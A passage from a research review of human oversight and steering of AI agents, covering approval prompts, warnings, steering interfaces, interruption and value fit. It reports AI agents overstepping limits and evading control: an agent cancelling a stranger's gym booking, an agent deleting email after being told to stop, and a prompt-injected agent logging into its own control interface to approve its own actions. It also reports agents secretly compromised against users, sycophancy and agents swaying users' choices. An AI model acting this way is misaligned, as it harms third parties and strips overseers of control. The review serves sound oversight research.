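| Details, instructions and full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with a statement of consequences | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points when people saw the full log instead of the short description. The statement of consequences was associated with a further drop, which Hossain and colleagues estimate at 7.9 points after adjusting for differences between people and scenarios. That estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. They have slightly better evidence that people decided about five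 seconds faster with the statement than with the log.

More information also made people refuse more harmless requests, 17 of 120 instead of 10, though the increase could be partly chance. It is much too small for a general rise in suspicion to explain the fall in unsafe approvals.

The statement didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such unsafe requests with the log and the same number with the statement. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files. The volunteers also saw only accurate statements. A confident but wrong statement could cause the automation bias that statements are meant to prevent, and Hossain and colleagues recommend testing this next.

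### When the agent has been turned against its user

The volunteers in the invoice study knew that their job was to approve or refuse requests. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, studied people who were just using an agent to complete tasks. They recruited 303 people online, most of them frequent users of AI, and gave each person three tasks from a set of nine, such as choosing a job candidate, writing a medical report or answering email. Without telling participants, the researchers had compromised the agent in every task so that it worked against the user, for example by favouring a particular candidate or leaking private information. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted "unsure" as a yes.

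Each participant received one of three warnings. Only 8.6% of those who got a general notice at the start reported something odd, compared with 20.0% of those who got a reminder beside every response and 25.0% of those who got an alert that interrupted the task when the agent produced something suspicious. Fewer could explain what was wrong, from 2.7% with the notice to 17.2% with the alert.

The warnings helped most when the problem was easy to check. The interrupting alert raised the share of participants who noticed something wrong from 6% to 40% for a badly written cover letter and from 10% to 50% for a web search. The share rose only from 9% to 15% for email and from 8% to 15% for a travel booking, where users had to look up the real fare to see that the price was inflated. Participants rated the medical task as the most dangerous, but noticed the manipulation in only 7.3% of cases.

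Warnings could also backfire. People who missed the manipulation despite a reminder or alert often trusted the agent more afterward, because they took the warning as a sign that the system was protecting them. One said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety".

The ranking of the warnings is uncertain. The paper describes three groups of about 100 people in one place and groups of 183, 60 and 60 in another, and its overall rate of 14.1% is consistent only with the unequal group sizes. Groups of 60 are too small to show that an alert works better than a constant reminder, although both probably work better than a notice at the start. Every task also involved a compromised agent, so the study can't show how often the warnings would have made people suspicious of a trustworthy one. People who notice something odd may also fail to stop it.

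### Which design changes have evidence behind them

The best-supported change is to put the user's original instructions, the exact action and the relevant history into the prompt. Compared with a short description, a longer prompt that stated the consequences raised the catch rate by 31 percentage points, but added 6 points to the false-block rate and 17 seconds to each decision. Suppose a wrongly blocked action costs $1 and the reviewer's time is worth $60 an hour. The longer prompt is then worthwhile if a harmful action would do more than about $110 of damage when one action in 100 is harmful, or about $11,000 when one in 10,000 is. These estimates are optimistic, because half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, far more than in ordinary work. Longer prompts therefore make sense for payments, private data and permanent deletions, but not for every command.

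Stating consequences is a promising way to make those prompts faster to read, provided that the statement comes from an independent record. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which data went into which file. It detected 107 of 120 violations when it had a complete record of the agent's actions, and did worse with an incomplete one. The monitor can also block violations. In tests with two small open models as agents, this cut the number of unsafe actions carried out from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other, out of 120 runs each. Each agent also completed four fewer harmless runs. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the monitor handle clear violations and, when it can't tell, asking a person and explaining what is missing.

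The case for the checklist is weaker. The checklist may help people find errors faster, but it didn't help them find more, and it may make them more confident when they are wrong. An interrupting alert seems useful when it points to something the user can check in a few seconds. It also requires software that can recognise suspicious output and raises few enough false alarms that people don't learn to dismiss them.

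Holding changes back until the user accepts them avoids some of these problems, because the user can review actual effects while they are still reversible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that does this. It also asks before an agent reads sensitive files, since nobody can undo the leak of a password. In 11 tests with hidden side effects, agents that could see the record of their changes noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other three, the changes stayed on hold, which protects the user only if the user spots them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions for the user.

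Other proposals are reasonable but untested. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest flagging statements such as "all tests pass" when the log contains no action that could have established them. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts make clear whether the user can reverse an action, and that users be able to reject an agent's whole approach as well as a single step. Several participants in the first Microsoft study similarly wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval, but they could only accept or refuse.

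## Steering a system while it works

An overseer who can only allow or refuse an action cannot tell the agent what to do instead. Steering lets the person agree on a plan with the agent, answer its questions, interrupt it or take over the controls. Developers recommend steering both for better results and for safety, but most experiments have measured only the results.

### How steering works in Magentic-UI

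Microsoft's Magentic-UI offers all of these. A coordinating model, called the Orchestrator, drafts the plan and gives each step to a specialised agent, such as one that operates the browser or one that writes code. The Orchestrator keeps checking whether the current step is finished and whether the plan needs replacing.

A plan restricts the agent less than it might seem to. Mozannar and colleagues found that the median plan had only two steps on three of their four sets of test tasks, and that the agent often did more within a step than the step's description implied. A user who accepts such a plan agrees to a general direction but leaves most of the decisions open.

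To ask a question, the Orchestrator assigns the user a step, as it would any other member of the team. A short written description specifies that it should do this to clarify the task or to get help after the other agents have failed, for example on a CAPTCHA. Mozannar and colleagues settled on this wording by trying the system out, because they had no data on when to interrupt users. In their user study of 12 people, several wanted more clarifying questions, while others found some of the approval requests unnecessary. Three thought it excessive to have to approve a revised plan after requesting the revision themselves.

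Users can also pause the agent at any point and type a correction, or take control immediately by clicking in its browser. Ten of the 12 participants tried to change the plan during a run, with mixed success. One complained that the agent seemed to have "a set idea of what it wanted to do". Four wanted to rerun the task from an earlier step, which would help when a user notices a mistake only after the agent has built on it.

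*CowPilot*, a browser extension that Huq, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed at Carnegie Mellon University, highlights the agent's next action for up to five seconds and then carries it out unless the user objects. The user is therefore "on the loop", able to intervene but not required to approve each action. If the user takes over, the extension records their clicks and translates them into terms the agent can follow, so the user doesn't have to explain them. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for scientists that puts the plan in a shared document. The scientist can assign each step to the agent or to themselves, correct a step's output, and rerun the steps that depend on it.

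### Does steering improve the work?

Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI on 162 questions from GAIA, a collection of research problems with short answers that a computer can check. Language models simulated two users. One had a human-written plan for solving each problem, and the other had no special information but ran on a stronger model than the agent. Huq and colleagues tested CowPilot on 27 web tasks, with three of the paper's authors as the users. In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) recruited 99 people for 150 sessions of working with an agent on a travel plan, a review of related research or a data analysis.

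| System | Who steered | Agent alone | Agent with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-UI | Simulated user with a solution plan | 30.3% correct | 51.9% correct |
| Magentic-UI | Simulated user on a stronger model | 30.3% correct | 42.6% correct |
| CowPilot | Three of the authors | 48% completed | 95% completed |
| Collaborative Gym | 99 recruited people | n/a | Beat the agent's solo work in 86% (travel), 74% (data) and 66% (research) of comparisons |

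The first row probably overstates the value of steering. With the solution plan, the number of correct answers rose from 49 to 84. But the agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks, or about 16, so more than half of the improvement must have come from elsewhere. Some of it may have come from feedback on the agent's plan. Some may also have come from the simulated user, which answered the question itself if the agent didn't. This happened in 18% of tasks, or about 29, and the solution plans often contained the correct answer. Mozannar and colleagues took care to stop the simulated user from leaking that answer to the agent, but a user who answers on the agent's behalf isn't steering it.

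In the second row, the stronger model steering the agent was OpenAI's o4-mini, and the agent ran on GPT-4o. When Magentic-UI ran on o4-mini without any user, it scored 42.5% on a separate set of GAIA questions. The two sets may differ in difficulty, but on these figures, replacing GPT-4o with o4-mini would have raised the score about as much as having o4-mini steer it.

In CowPilot, real people took an average of 1.1 steps per task when working with the agent, compared with 9.9 when working alone. They completed 89% of the tasks alone, so working with the agent gained them one or two tasks in 27. They were also authors of the paper, so they knew the tool better than ordinary users would. With a much weaker model, the agent completed 4% of tasks alone and 81% with human help, which is fewer than people completed without the agent.

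Collaborative Gym provides the best evidence that steering improves results, because its participants were outsiders with relevant expertise or a practical need for the work. Even for the research reviews, where the advantage was smallest, the 95% confidence interval runs from 53% to 79%. The participants may have favoured work they had helped to produce. Giving the solo agent only the original request was fair, because one of the main purposes of steering is to let people add what they forgot to mention.

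Steering can also leave work unfinished. Shao and colleagues ran the same kinds of tasks with simulated users and a limit of 30 steps. When the agent collaborated, the average quality of the travel plans it finished rose from 0.59 to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the share it finished fell from 87% to 74%. If unfinished plans count as zero, the average falls from 0.52 to 0.49. By the same calculation, the average score for data analysis falls from 0.40 to 0.39, and the average for research reviews rises from 0.56 to 0.64. Sessions with real people always produced a result, which Shao and colleagues attribute to the participants' efforts to get the task done.

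In Feng and colleagues' Cocoa study, sixteen researchers used Cocoa and an ordinary chat window, both running the same agent. The study didn't test the agent working alone. Participants rated Cocoa easier to steer (a median of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for the chat window), but their ratings of usefulness didn't differ significantly. With Cocoa, they spent less of the session just inspecting output (34% instead of 54%) and more of it correcting the output (15% instead of 3%). These results show that people will steer more when it is convenient. However, the ratings measure how steerable the system felt, and Yan's participants felt equally in control with rules that protected them less.

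Having these controls doesn't guarantee a good result. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people could edit Magentic-UI's plan, interrupt the agent and take over. Still, 16 of the 31 attempts they completed were wrong, in part because people missed errors in the agent's log.

### Stronger agents and the missing measure of harm

All four systems ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that current agents have far surpassed. Users have less to correct when an agent makes fewer mistakes. By July 2025, the best autonomous system on GAIA's public ranking scored 80%, well above Magentic-UI's score with help. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This suggests that better agents need less steering, although the staff may also have become more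 trusting or learned to write better instructions.

Better models may reduce users' need to correct mistakes more than their need to state preferences. Participants in the Magentic-UI study usually edited a plan to add something personal, and a more capable agent would still need to be told that its user hates early flights. Some participants also wanted to enter sensitive information themselves, however good the agent was.

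The more serious limitation is that the comparisons measured whether the work was right or people liked it, not whether the agent did any damage along the way. Help with a login page, for example, lets an agent complete more tasks but also gives it access to an account where it can do harm. Mozannar and colleagues did test Magentic-UI against 24 attack scenarios, such as a fake browser update and web pages with hidden instructions, and none succeeded with the default settings. But those settings combined requests for approval with a sealed-off environment that held none of the user's passwords, so the test can't show how much of the protection came from the user.

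Chen and colleagues came closer to measuring harm by counting an agent's problematic actions on live websites. Their four forms of oversight differed in how the person and agent divided the work and how closely the person was involved. The forms built around a plan did more to prevent problematic actions than to help people stop them. The study's qualitative findings suggest this was because intervening depended partly on the controls people had, but also on whether they could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement.

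This suggests that planning helps more by preventing mistakes than by helping people supervise the agent. A plan may settle a question that the agent would otherwise guess at, such as which website to buy from. It doesn't help much with a problem that neither the person nor the agent foresaw. None of the four forms was best overall in participants' own ratings, and the forms differed most clearly in how much people trusted the agent.

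### Why people reject plans more often than actions

Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. If so, developers could make oversight more effective by asking people to review plans and automating the review of individual actions.

But a plan also contains more to disagree with than a single permission prompt. Suppose a user objects to 3% of an agent's choices, whether the choices come one at a time or together. If a plan contains 16 independent choices and the user rejects it whenever they object to any of them, they will reject 1 − 0.97¹⁶ of plans, or about 39%. The gap could therefore arise even if people read plans and permission prompts with equal care.

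Users also care more about the choices in a plan than about the details of execution. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. A user can easily have an opinion on whether a website needs a login page but none on which command installs it. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent hasn't started carrying it out.

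None of these explanations requires the user to be looking for danger. Someone who sends a plan back because they prefer a different design may overlook a step that would delete their backups. To test whether people scrutinise plans better than permission prompts, researchers could insert the same harmful step into a plan for some users and into a permission prompt for others, then compare how often each group catches it. They would also need to check why people rejected the plan, since a user who disliked the design could block the harmful step without noticing it.

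*Babysitting AI Agents* proposes extending this kind of review to the whole task. The interface would track the user's "mandate", their expectations of how the agent should do the work, and the user would oversee changes to it instead of approving each action. The agent might check with a traveller before exceeding the budget, but not before opening each hotel's page. The proposal depends on software that detects when the agent has departed from the mandate.

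### From approving to interrupting

People change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. In data on Claude Code that Anthropic published in February 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

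Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the same figures also fit a decline in oversight. Users who approve every action can object at the prompt, so they have little need to interrupt. When the prompts disappear, some of those objections will become interruptions, so interruptions can rise even if users object less often overall. Anthropic's later study found that each instruction sets off about ten actions on average, so interrupting 9% of turns is roughly one interruption per 110 actions. The experienced users also liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have been more trusting from the start.

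People's reasons for interrupting the agent provide little evidence about safety. In 32% of cases, the person was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other common reasons were that the person had enough help to continue alone, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Preventing harm wasn't among the five most common reasons, though some of the corrections may have prevented it.

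Interrupting is also only one part of how experienced users oversee agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers, most of whom used agents daily, and identifies four kinds of oversight. The developers configured the agent before giving it a task, planned with it, monitored it as it worked and reviewed the result. The first two happen before the agent starts work, so a study that counts only approvals and interruptions would miss them.

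Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct, so they could miss defects the tests didn't catch. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and the study sought out experienced people at well-resourced firms. Less expert users may do less of all four.

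Expertise seems to matter when a task goes wrong. Among Claude Code sessions that ran into trouble, experts reached a verifiable success, such as passing tests, in 15%, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. These figures are adjusted for the type and value of the work. However, a model judged both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, so it may have rated some people as experts because their sessions went well.

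### What an interruption needs

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a guide by Passi and Singh (2026) based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, argues that people can intervene meaningfully only if they have enough knowledge, visibility and control to act before a small deviation becomes a serious failure. In practice, a person interrupting a system needs a signal that something is wrong, enough time to act on it and a system that stops when told to.

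Many of the signals people respond to are obvious, and they are absent when an agent smoothly does the wrong thing. CowPilot's users often stepped in when the agent kept repeating an action that didn't work or clicked on something plainly wrong, such as "Customers" when it was looking for an order. The programmers Dissanayake and colleagues studied likewise reacted to visible failures and missed silent ones.

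The agent can provide a signal itself by stopping to ask. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval before acting. This signal works only when the agent recognises its own uncertainty, so an agent that is confidently wrong won't stop. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

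Users can miss the chance to steer an agent during both short and long turns. The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a user who looks away briefly may miss all of it. The longest turns, one in a thousand, last more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch for that long. A participant in the Magentic-UI study said that watching the agent the whole time "defeats the whole purpose". The problem is more severe for drivers who have to take over from an automated car.

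The damage done before an interruption takes effect is roughly the agent's speed multiplied by the total delay. If an agent deletes one email per second, and its user needs 30 seconds to notice and 10 more to reach the stop button, the user loses 40 emails. A faster user would lose fewer, but if the agent moved emails to a recycle bin instead, the user could recover all of them. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists a preference for reversible actions, such as drafts and trial runs, as one of five practical means of oversight, alongside pausing and takeover.

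Even a timely interruption fails if the agent doesn't obey it. In 2026, an AI safety researcher told her agent to stop deleting her email while some of it could still be saved, and the agent kept deleting. One case can't show how often this happens, but agents also ignore people in less dramatic ways. In Collaborative Gym's simulated sessions, the most common fault behind unfinished tasks was that the agent ignored its user's messages (46%).

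An order typed into a chat is only more text for the model to interpret, so the model may give it less weight than the original task. The model also may not receive the order until the current action ends. A stop button that shuts down the program running the agent works even when the model doesn't follow instructions, though it can leave a task half done and can't recall an email that has already gone out.

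The button also has to be out of the agent's reach. When Mozannar and colleagues switched off Magentic-UI's protections for a test, hidden instructions on a web page led the agent to log into its own control interface, where it could approve its own actions on the user's behalf.

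## Whether steering brings a system closer to human values

Supporters of steering also expect it to bring a system closer to human values. They argue that nobody can write down everything they want in advance, that people discover some of what they want only when they see results, and that a system can learn what people want from their reactions.

### What people leave out of a request

Suppose a woman asks an agent to find her a cheap flat near her office. It proposes one above a nightclub, so she adds that she needs quiet. The next is quiet but up five flights of stairs, and she remembers that her father walks with a stick. A third has a small garden, which she hadn't considered but now finds she would pay extra for. An agent working alone from her first request could easily have chosen the first flat.

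The human in the off-switch game knows from the start what an action is worth, but this tenant doesn't. She had always cared about sleep and her father and just hadn't mentioned them, but she only began to want a garden when she saw one.

Experimental evidence suggests that people struggle to put their wishes into words. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) describes a study in which participants made 13 choices and wrote instructions for an AI. One AI agent received the choices, another received the instructions, and both predicted what the person would choose next. The choices gave better predictions for about half of the participants and the instructions for a quarter, with no difference for the rest. A person who corrects an agent's proposals also reveals preferences through choices, but nobody in this experiment steered an agent while it worked.

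The evidence that standards shift during a task is weaker. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues often saw this among Magentic-UI users, but they studied only twelve people. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) summarises Anthropic's data on Claude Code, in which users attributed 5% of their interruptions to changed requirements. The true rate is probably higher, because users can also wait for the agent to finish and ask for the change in their next message.

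A system that receives a correction still has to work out how far it applies. The tenant may want quiet in every flat, or only in this one because it would be near a noisy street. *SPEAR* (2026), a set of design principles for agents, recommends telling users explicitly when a preference applies only to one booking and not to future trips. It also recommends keeping earlier choices open to revision, since people's goals change.

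A system that learns from people can also represent their preferences as more definite than they are. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), participants helped design agents through interviews, then each participant and their agent separately answered the same survey. They rarely gave opposite answers, but the agents expressed strong preferences more often than the participants and never chose "neither" of two options, as participants sometimes did. An agent like this would act on preferences its user doesn't have. The paper's title includes a warning that participation may lead to too much trust, a particular danger if people assume that an agent they helped design must represent them well.

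### A stranger on the waiting list

Even a system that understood its user perfectly could satisfy that user's wishes while harming someone else. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, points out that alignment is usually described as a system acting in accordance with human values, but this description doesn't specify whose values.

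An Australian case from 2026 shows that this requires little ill will. A man named Andrew asked an OpenClaw agent to book gym classes for him, and it found a way to book them weeks earlier than the gym allowed. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent discovered that the booking system let any user cancel anyone else's reservation. It tried this on the person in first place, and the cancellation went through, moving Andrew up to third. He asked the agent to undo the change, but it could not add the person back, according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*.

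Most of the details come from Andrew. Engadget names Anthropic as the company behind the agent, but neither Anthropic nor the developer of the booking software responded to Engadget's questions. ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber security agency, treated the report as an example of an agent completing the requested task in a way the user hadn't explicitly approved.

Defenders of steering can reply that the agent failed Andrew too. He wanted the cancellation reversed, so he might well have refused if the agent had asked him first. On this reading, the remedy is to involve the human more at the right moment. That seems correct, but it relies on Andrew's conscience. A user who cared only about getting into the class would have said yes, and the agent would then have been both fully steerable and fully aligned with its user. The idea of moving up the list also came from Andrew, during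 the task, and one person can move up a waiting list only if others move down or leave.

A user can steer an agent into harming others without breaking any rule. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents analysed the same data on questions from political science, public health, psychology and biology. When researchers assigned agents opposing prior beliefs, the agents often reported opposing conclusions. They explored different methods of analysis and tended to select the ones that supported their assigned belief. A campaigner who steers an agent the same way could get a respectable-looking analysis that fits the campaigner's values and misleads its readers.

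A better reply is that a system's values don't have to come only from steering. A developer can let users choose among flats, classes and methods while blocking actions that affect other people's accounts. The gym's software could have prevented the harm with an ordinary check on who was cancelling the reservation. These limits protect strangers because the user can't override them. That is a reason to combine steering with fixed rules, but it doesn't show that steering itself brings a system closer to the values of the people it affects.

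### When the agent steers the person

The argument for steering also assumes that information flows from the person to the system. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) tested how much the system influences the person. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect, worked with Claude Code on data from a fictional farming cooperative. Each had to estimate whether an advisory programme had made farms more productive and recommend expanding or ending it.

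*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices that participants faced, each with two defensible answers. Participants could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. They could compare farms' productivity levels, after adjusting for other differences, or compare changes in productivity over time. They could assess all member farms or only those in the programme. And they could weight farms by production or count each farm equally. The last choice is partly a question of values, because weighting by production gives a large farm more influence on the result than a smallholding.

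For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. Without telling participants, the researchers instructed the agent to make an honest case for that option. Participants chose it 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Participants were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. If nobody deliberately chose the opposite of what the agent recommended, the coin flip determined about 72% of the choices. In the other 28%, participants would have chosen the same option whatever the agent favoured, and the agent happened to agree with them half the time, which brings total agreement to 86%.

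An agent that treated these choices as evidence of what its users wanted would therefore mostly have learned how its own coin flips landed. Asking the users wouldn't have corrected the mistake. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

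The agent's preference for expanding or ending the programme had a smaller effect on the final recommendation, shifting recommendations by an estimated 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the agent could also influence the recommendation indirectly through the earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned preferences correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

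### How much of that influence is a problem

Many participants probably had no opinion for the agent to change. They knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, reports that in 77% of the decisions the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. Accepting a reasonable suggestion on a question you have no opinion about doesn't go against your values. But when participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time.

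The agent may also have improved the work. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. An analyst might reasonably accept some influence over defensible choices in return for fewer indefensible ones. That is a reason to use the agent, but there is little evidence here about whether the analyst's values shaped the result.

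A more obvious objection to the trial is that the researchers used hidden instructions to give the agent its preferences. In an essay on the trial, quoted in Heil's *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion* (2026), the management scholar Nicolai Foss cautions that these instructions amplified the agent's preferences, and that the result doesn't show how often experts defer in general. But ordinary agents have preferences too. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent 123 times without assigned preferences, it made the same combination of choices in 91% of runs. An agent with a consistent preference pushes all its users the same way, while one that chose at random would push them in different directions. Foss warns that three departments could then approve the same investment without having made three independent judgements.

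Models can also favor their own preferences when advising people who want something else. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a test of five leading models, each of which showed consistent preferences. The researchers asked the models to advise simulated users about donations, including some whose priorities conflicted with the model's preferences. All five gave advice that matched their own preferences. The trial with statisticians suggests that many real users wouldn't argue back.

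Still, an agent working alone would have been no improvement, because it would have followed its assigned preference every time, while participants overruled it in 14% of choices. Steering brought in some human judgement, but much less than the participants' own accounts suggest.

Better designs might bring in more of the user's values. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents make the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view before offering their own. In the trial, the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and in 39% of decisions participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Either change would address one of these weaknesses, but the trial tested neither. Asking first should at least leave a record of what the user thought before the agent could change it.

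### Conversations people like and later regret

In the farming trial, the agent argued for a position. A system that simply agrees with its user can also weaken the user's judgement, and may still seem very well aligned.

Anthropic looked for signs of this in about 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer chat service, from one week in December 2025. The researchers studied what they call disempowerment, which happens when talking to the AI gives people false beliefs, shifts their value judgements away from the values they actually hold, or leads them to act against those values. They couldn't observe what happened to people afterwards, so they had a model grade each conversation on its potential for these effects and checked its grades against human grades.

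The model flagged severe potential for false beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each type. Rates were highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Typically, Claude labelled somebody's partner "toxic" or wrote a complete message for the user to send to a family member.

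The users were steering throughout, by asking what to do or whether they were wrong, and they usually accepted the answer with little resistance. Anthropic concludes that the problem came from people voluntarily giving up their judgement and Claude going along with it. More opportunities to steer wouldn't have helped these users, because they were already using their opportunities to ask Claude for a verdict.

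Users also gave a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings fell below the usual level when there were signs that the user had acted on a distorted value judgement or sent a message that didn't reflect their values. One such user wrote, "I should have listened to my intuition". But people who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations favourably. Asking people again later would therefore reveal some of the harm but miss cases where the person still believes what the AI told them.

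These ratings come from people who chose to give feedback, so they may not represent users in general. The study also can't show that the conversations caused anything, because some people would have sent the angry message anyway.

An experimental paper by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, provides better evidence of cause and effect. It concerns sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with and flatter their users. The researchers found that models endorsed users' behaviour considerably more often than other people did, even when the behaviour was harmful. In experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. But they trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again. If developers train a model on such reactions, they will make it more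 sycophantic.

One reply is that developers can fix sycophancy without giving up on steering. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined with each generation of its models, but that reducing it won't be enough because users help create the pattern. Another reply is that people have a right to take bad advice. A friend who agrees with everything you say is popular but bad for your judgement, and nobody proposes banning such friends. This is a fair argument for letting people use these systems as they like, but it implies that their approval is a poor measure of whether a system fits their values.

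### What a measure of value fit would have to compare

Any comparison of steered and autonomous work needs a standard for how well each fits human values. The difficulty lies in choosing the standard.

The farming trial shows how much the measured fit between choices and values can depend on when participants are asked. Suppose every participant had held a private preference on each choice before meeting the agent, unrelated to the coin flips. An autonomous agent would have matched those preferences 50% of the time. With steering, the 28% of choices that participants made themselves would all match, as would half of the 72% that the coin settled, for a total of 64%, an improvement of 14 percentage points. If the researchers had instead asked participants at the end whether they endorsed the choices, and all of them had said yes, the steered agent would have appeared to fit perfectly.

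A measure therefore needs a record of what people wanted before the agent offered its opinion. That record isn't enough on its own, because it would count the tenant who discovered that she wanted a garden as a failure. An observer can't distinguish her new wish from a statistician's new enthusiasm for yield per hectare. Researchers could try to separate the two cases by randomly assigning people to agents that suggest different things. If people arrive at the same wish whichever agent they work with, they probably discovered it for themselves. Researchers could also ask people again weeks later, once they have lived with the result, and ask others affected by the decision, such as the other people on the waiting list.

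The measure should also separate what a system decides from the reasons it gives. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes an experiment with AI advisers that matched participants' values in their recommendations, in their stated reasons or in both. When participants read the advice, they chose the adviser that matched their values only in its reasons 10.1% more often than the one that matched only in its recommendation. That preference weakened when they picked advisers for new tasks. People may therefore think a system shares their values because it talks about them convincingly, even when its decisions don't fit those values. Participants were also warier of advisers with more autonomy, choosing to have none in 12% of cases where the adviser would only be consulted, 27% where it would write a draft and 38% where it would act for them.

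The steering experiments on Magentic-UI, CowPilot, Cocoa and Collaborative Gym didn't measure value fit in this way. Collaborative Gym came closest by asking people to compare steered and autonomous work, but it didn't record their preferences independently of the agent or ask other people the work might affect. The farming trial isolated the agent's influence on its user, but it didn't compare how well steered and autonomous work matched what the user had wanted beforehand.

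## Evidence from driving, medicine and public decisions

Few experiments with agents compare the person, the system and the two together on the same tasks, but many experiments with other kinds of AI do. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, with tasks such as classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code.

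### Better than the person, or better than the best of the two

Vaccaro and colleagues compared people working with AI against two baselines. The easier one to beat was the same kind of person working alone, and the harder one was either the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. They expressed the results as Hedges' g, the standardised difference that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used for their checklist.

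| Comparison | g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) |
| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |

AI helped people on average, but a person and an AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. In one experiment, people sorting photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone and the AI was right 73% of the time, but together they reached 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right only 55% of the time and the AI was again right 73% of the time. Together they scored 69%, which was better than people alone but worse than the AI alone.

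Someone deciding whether to add a human check to an AI system needs to compare the pair with the AI alone. Where the AI was stronger, the −0.54 in the table is already that comparison, and it means that adding a person made the results worse. Where the person was stronger, the pair beat the person and therefore also the AI. Adding a person to the bird classifier raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, while adding one to the review detector lowered it by 4 points.

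Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer. In over 95% of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. Those showed a gain of 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so this could easily be chance.

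The results also depended on the type of task. Pairs showed a loss on decisions between fixed options (−0.27) and a gain on open-ended work such as writing (0.19, though the interval includes zero). Answering a permission prompt is a decision between fixed options, while steering an agent's plan is closer to open-ended work.

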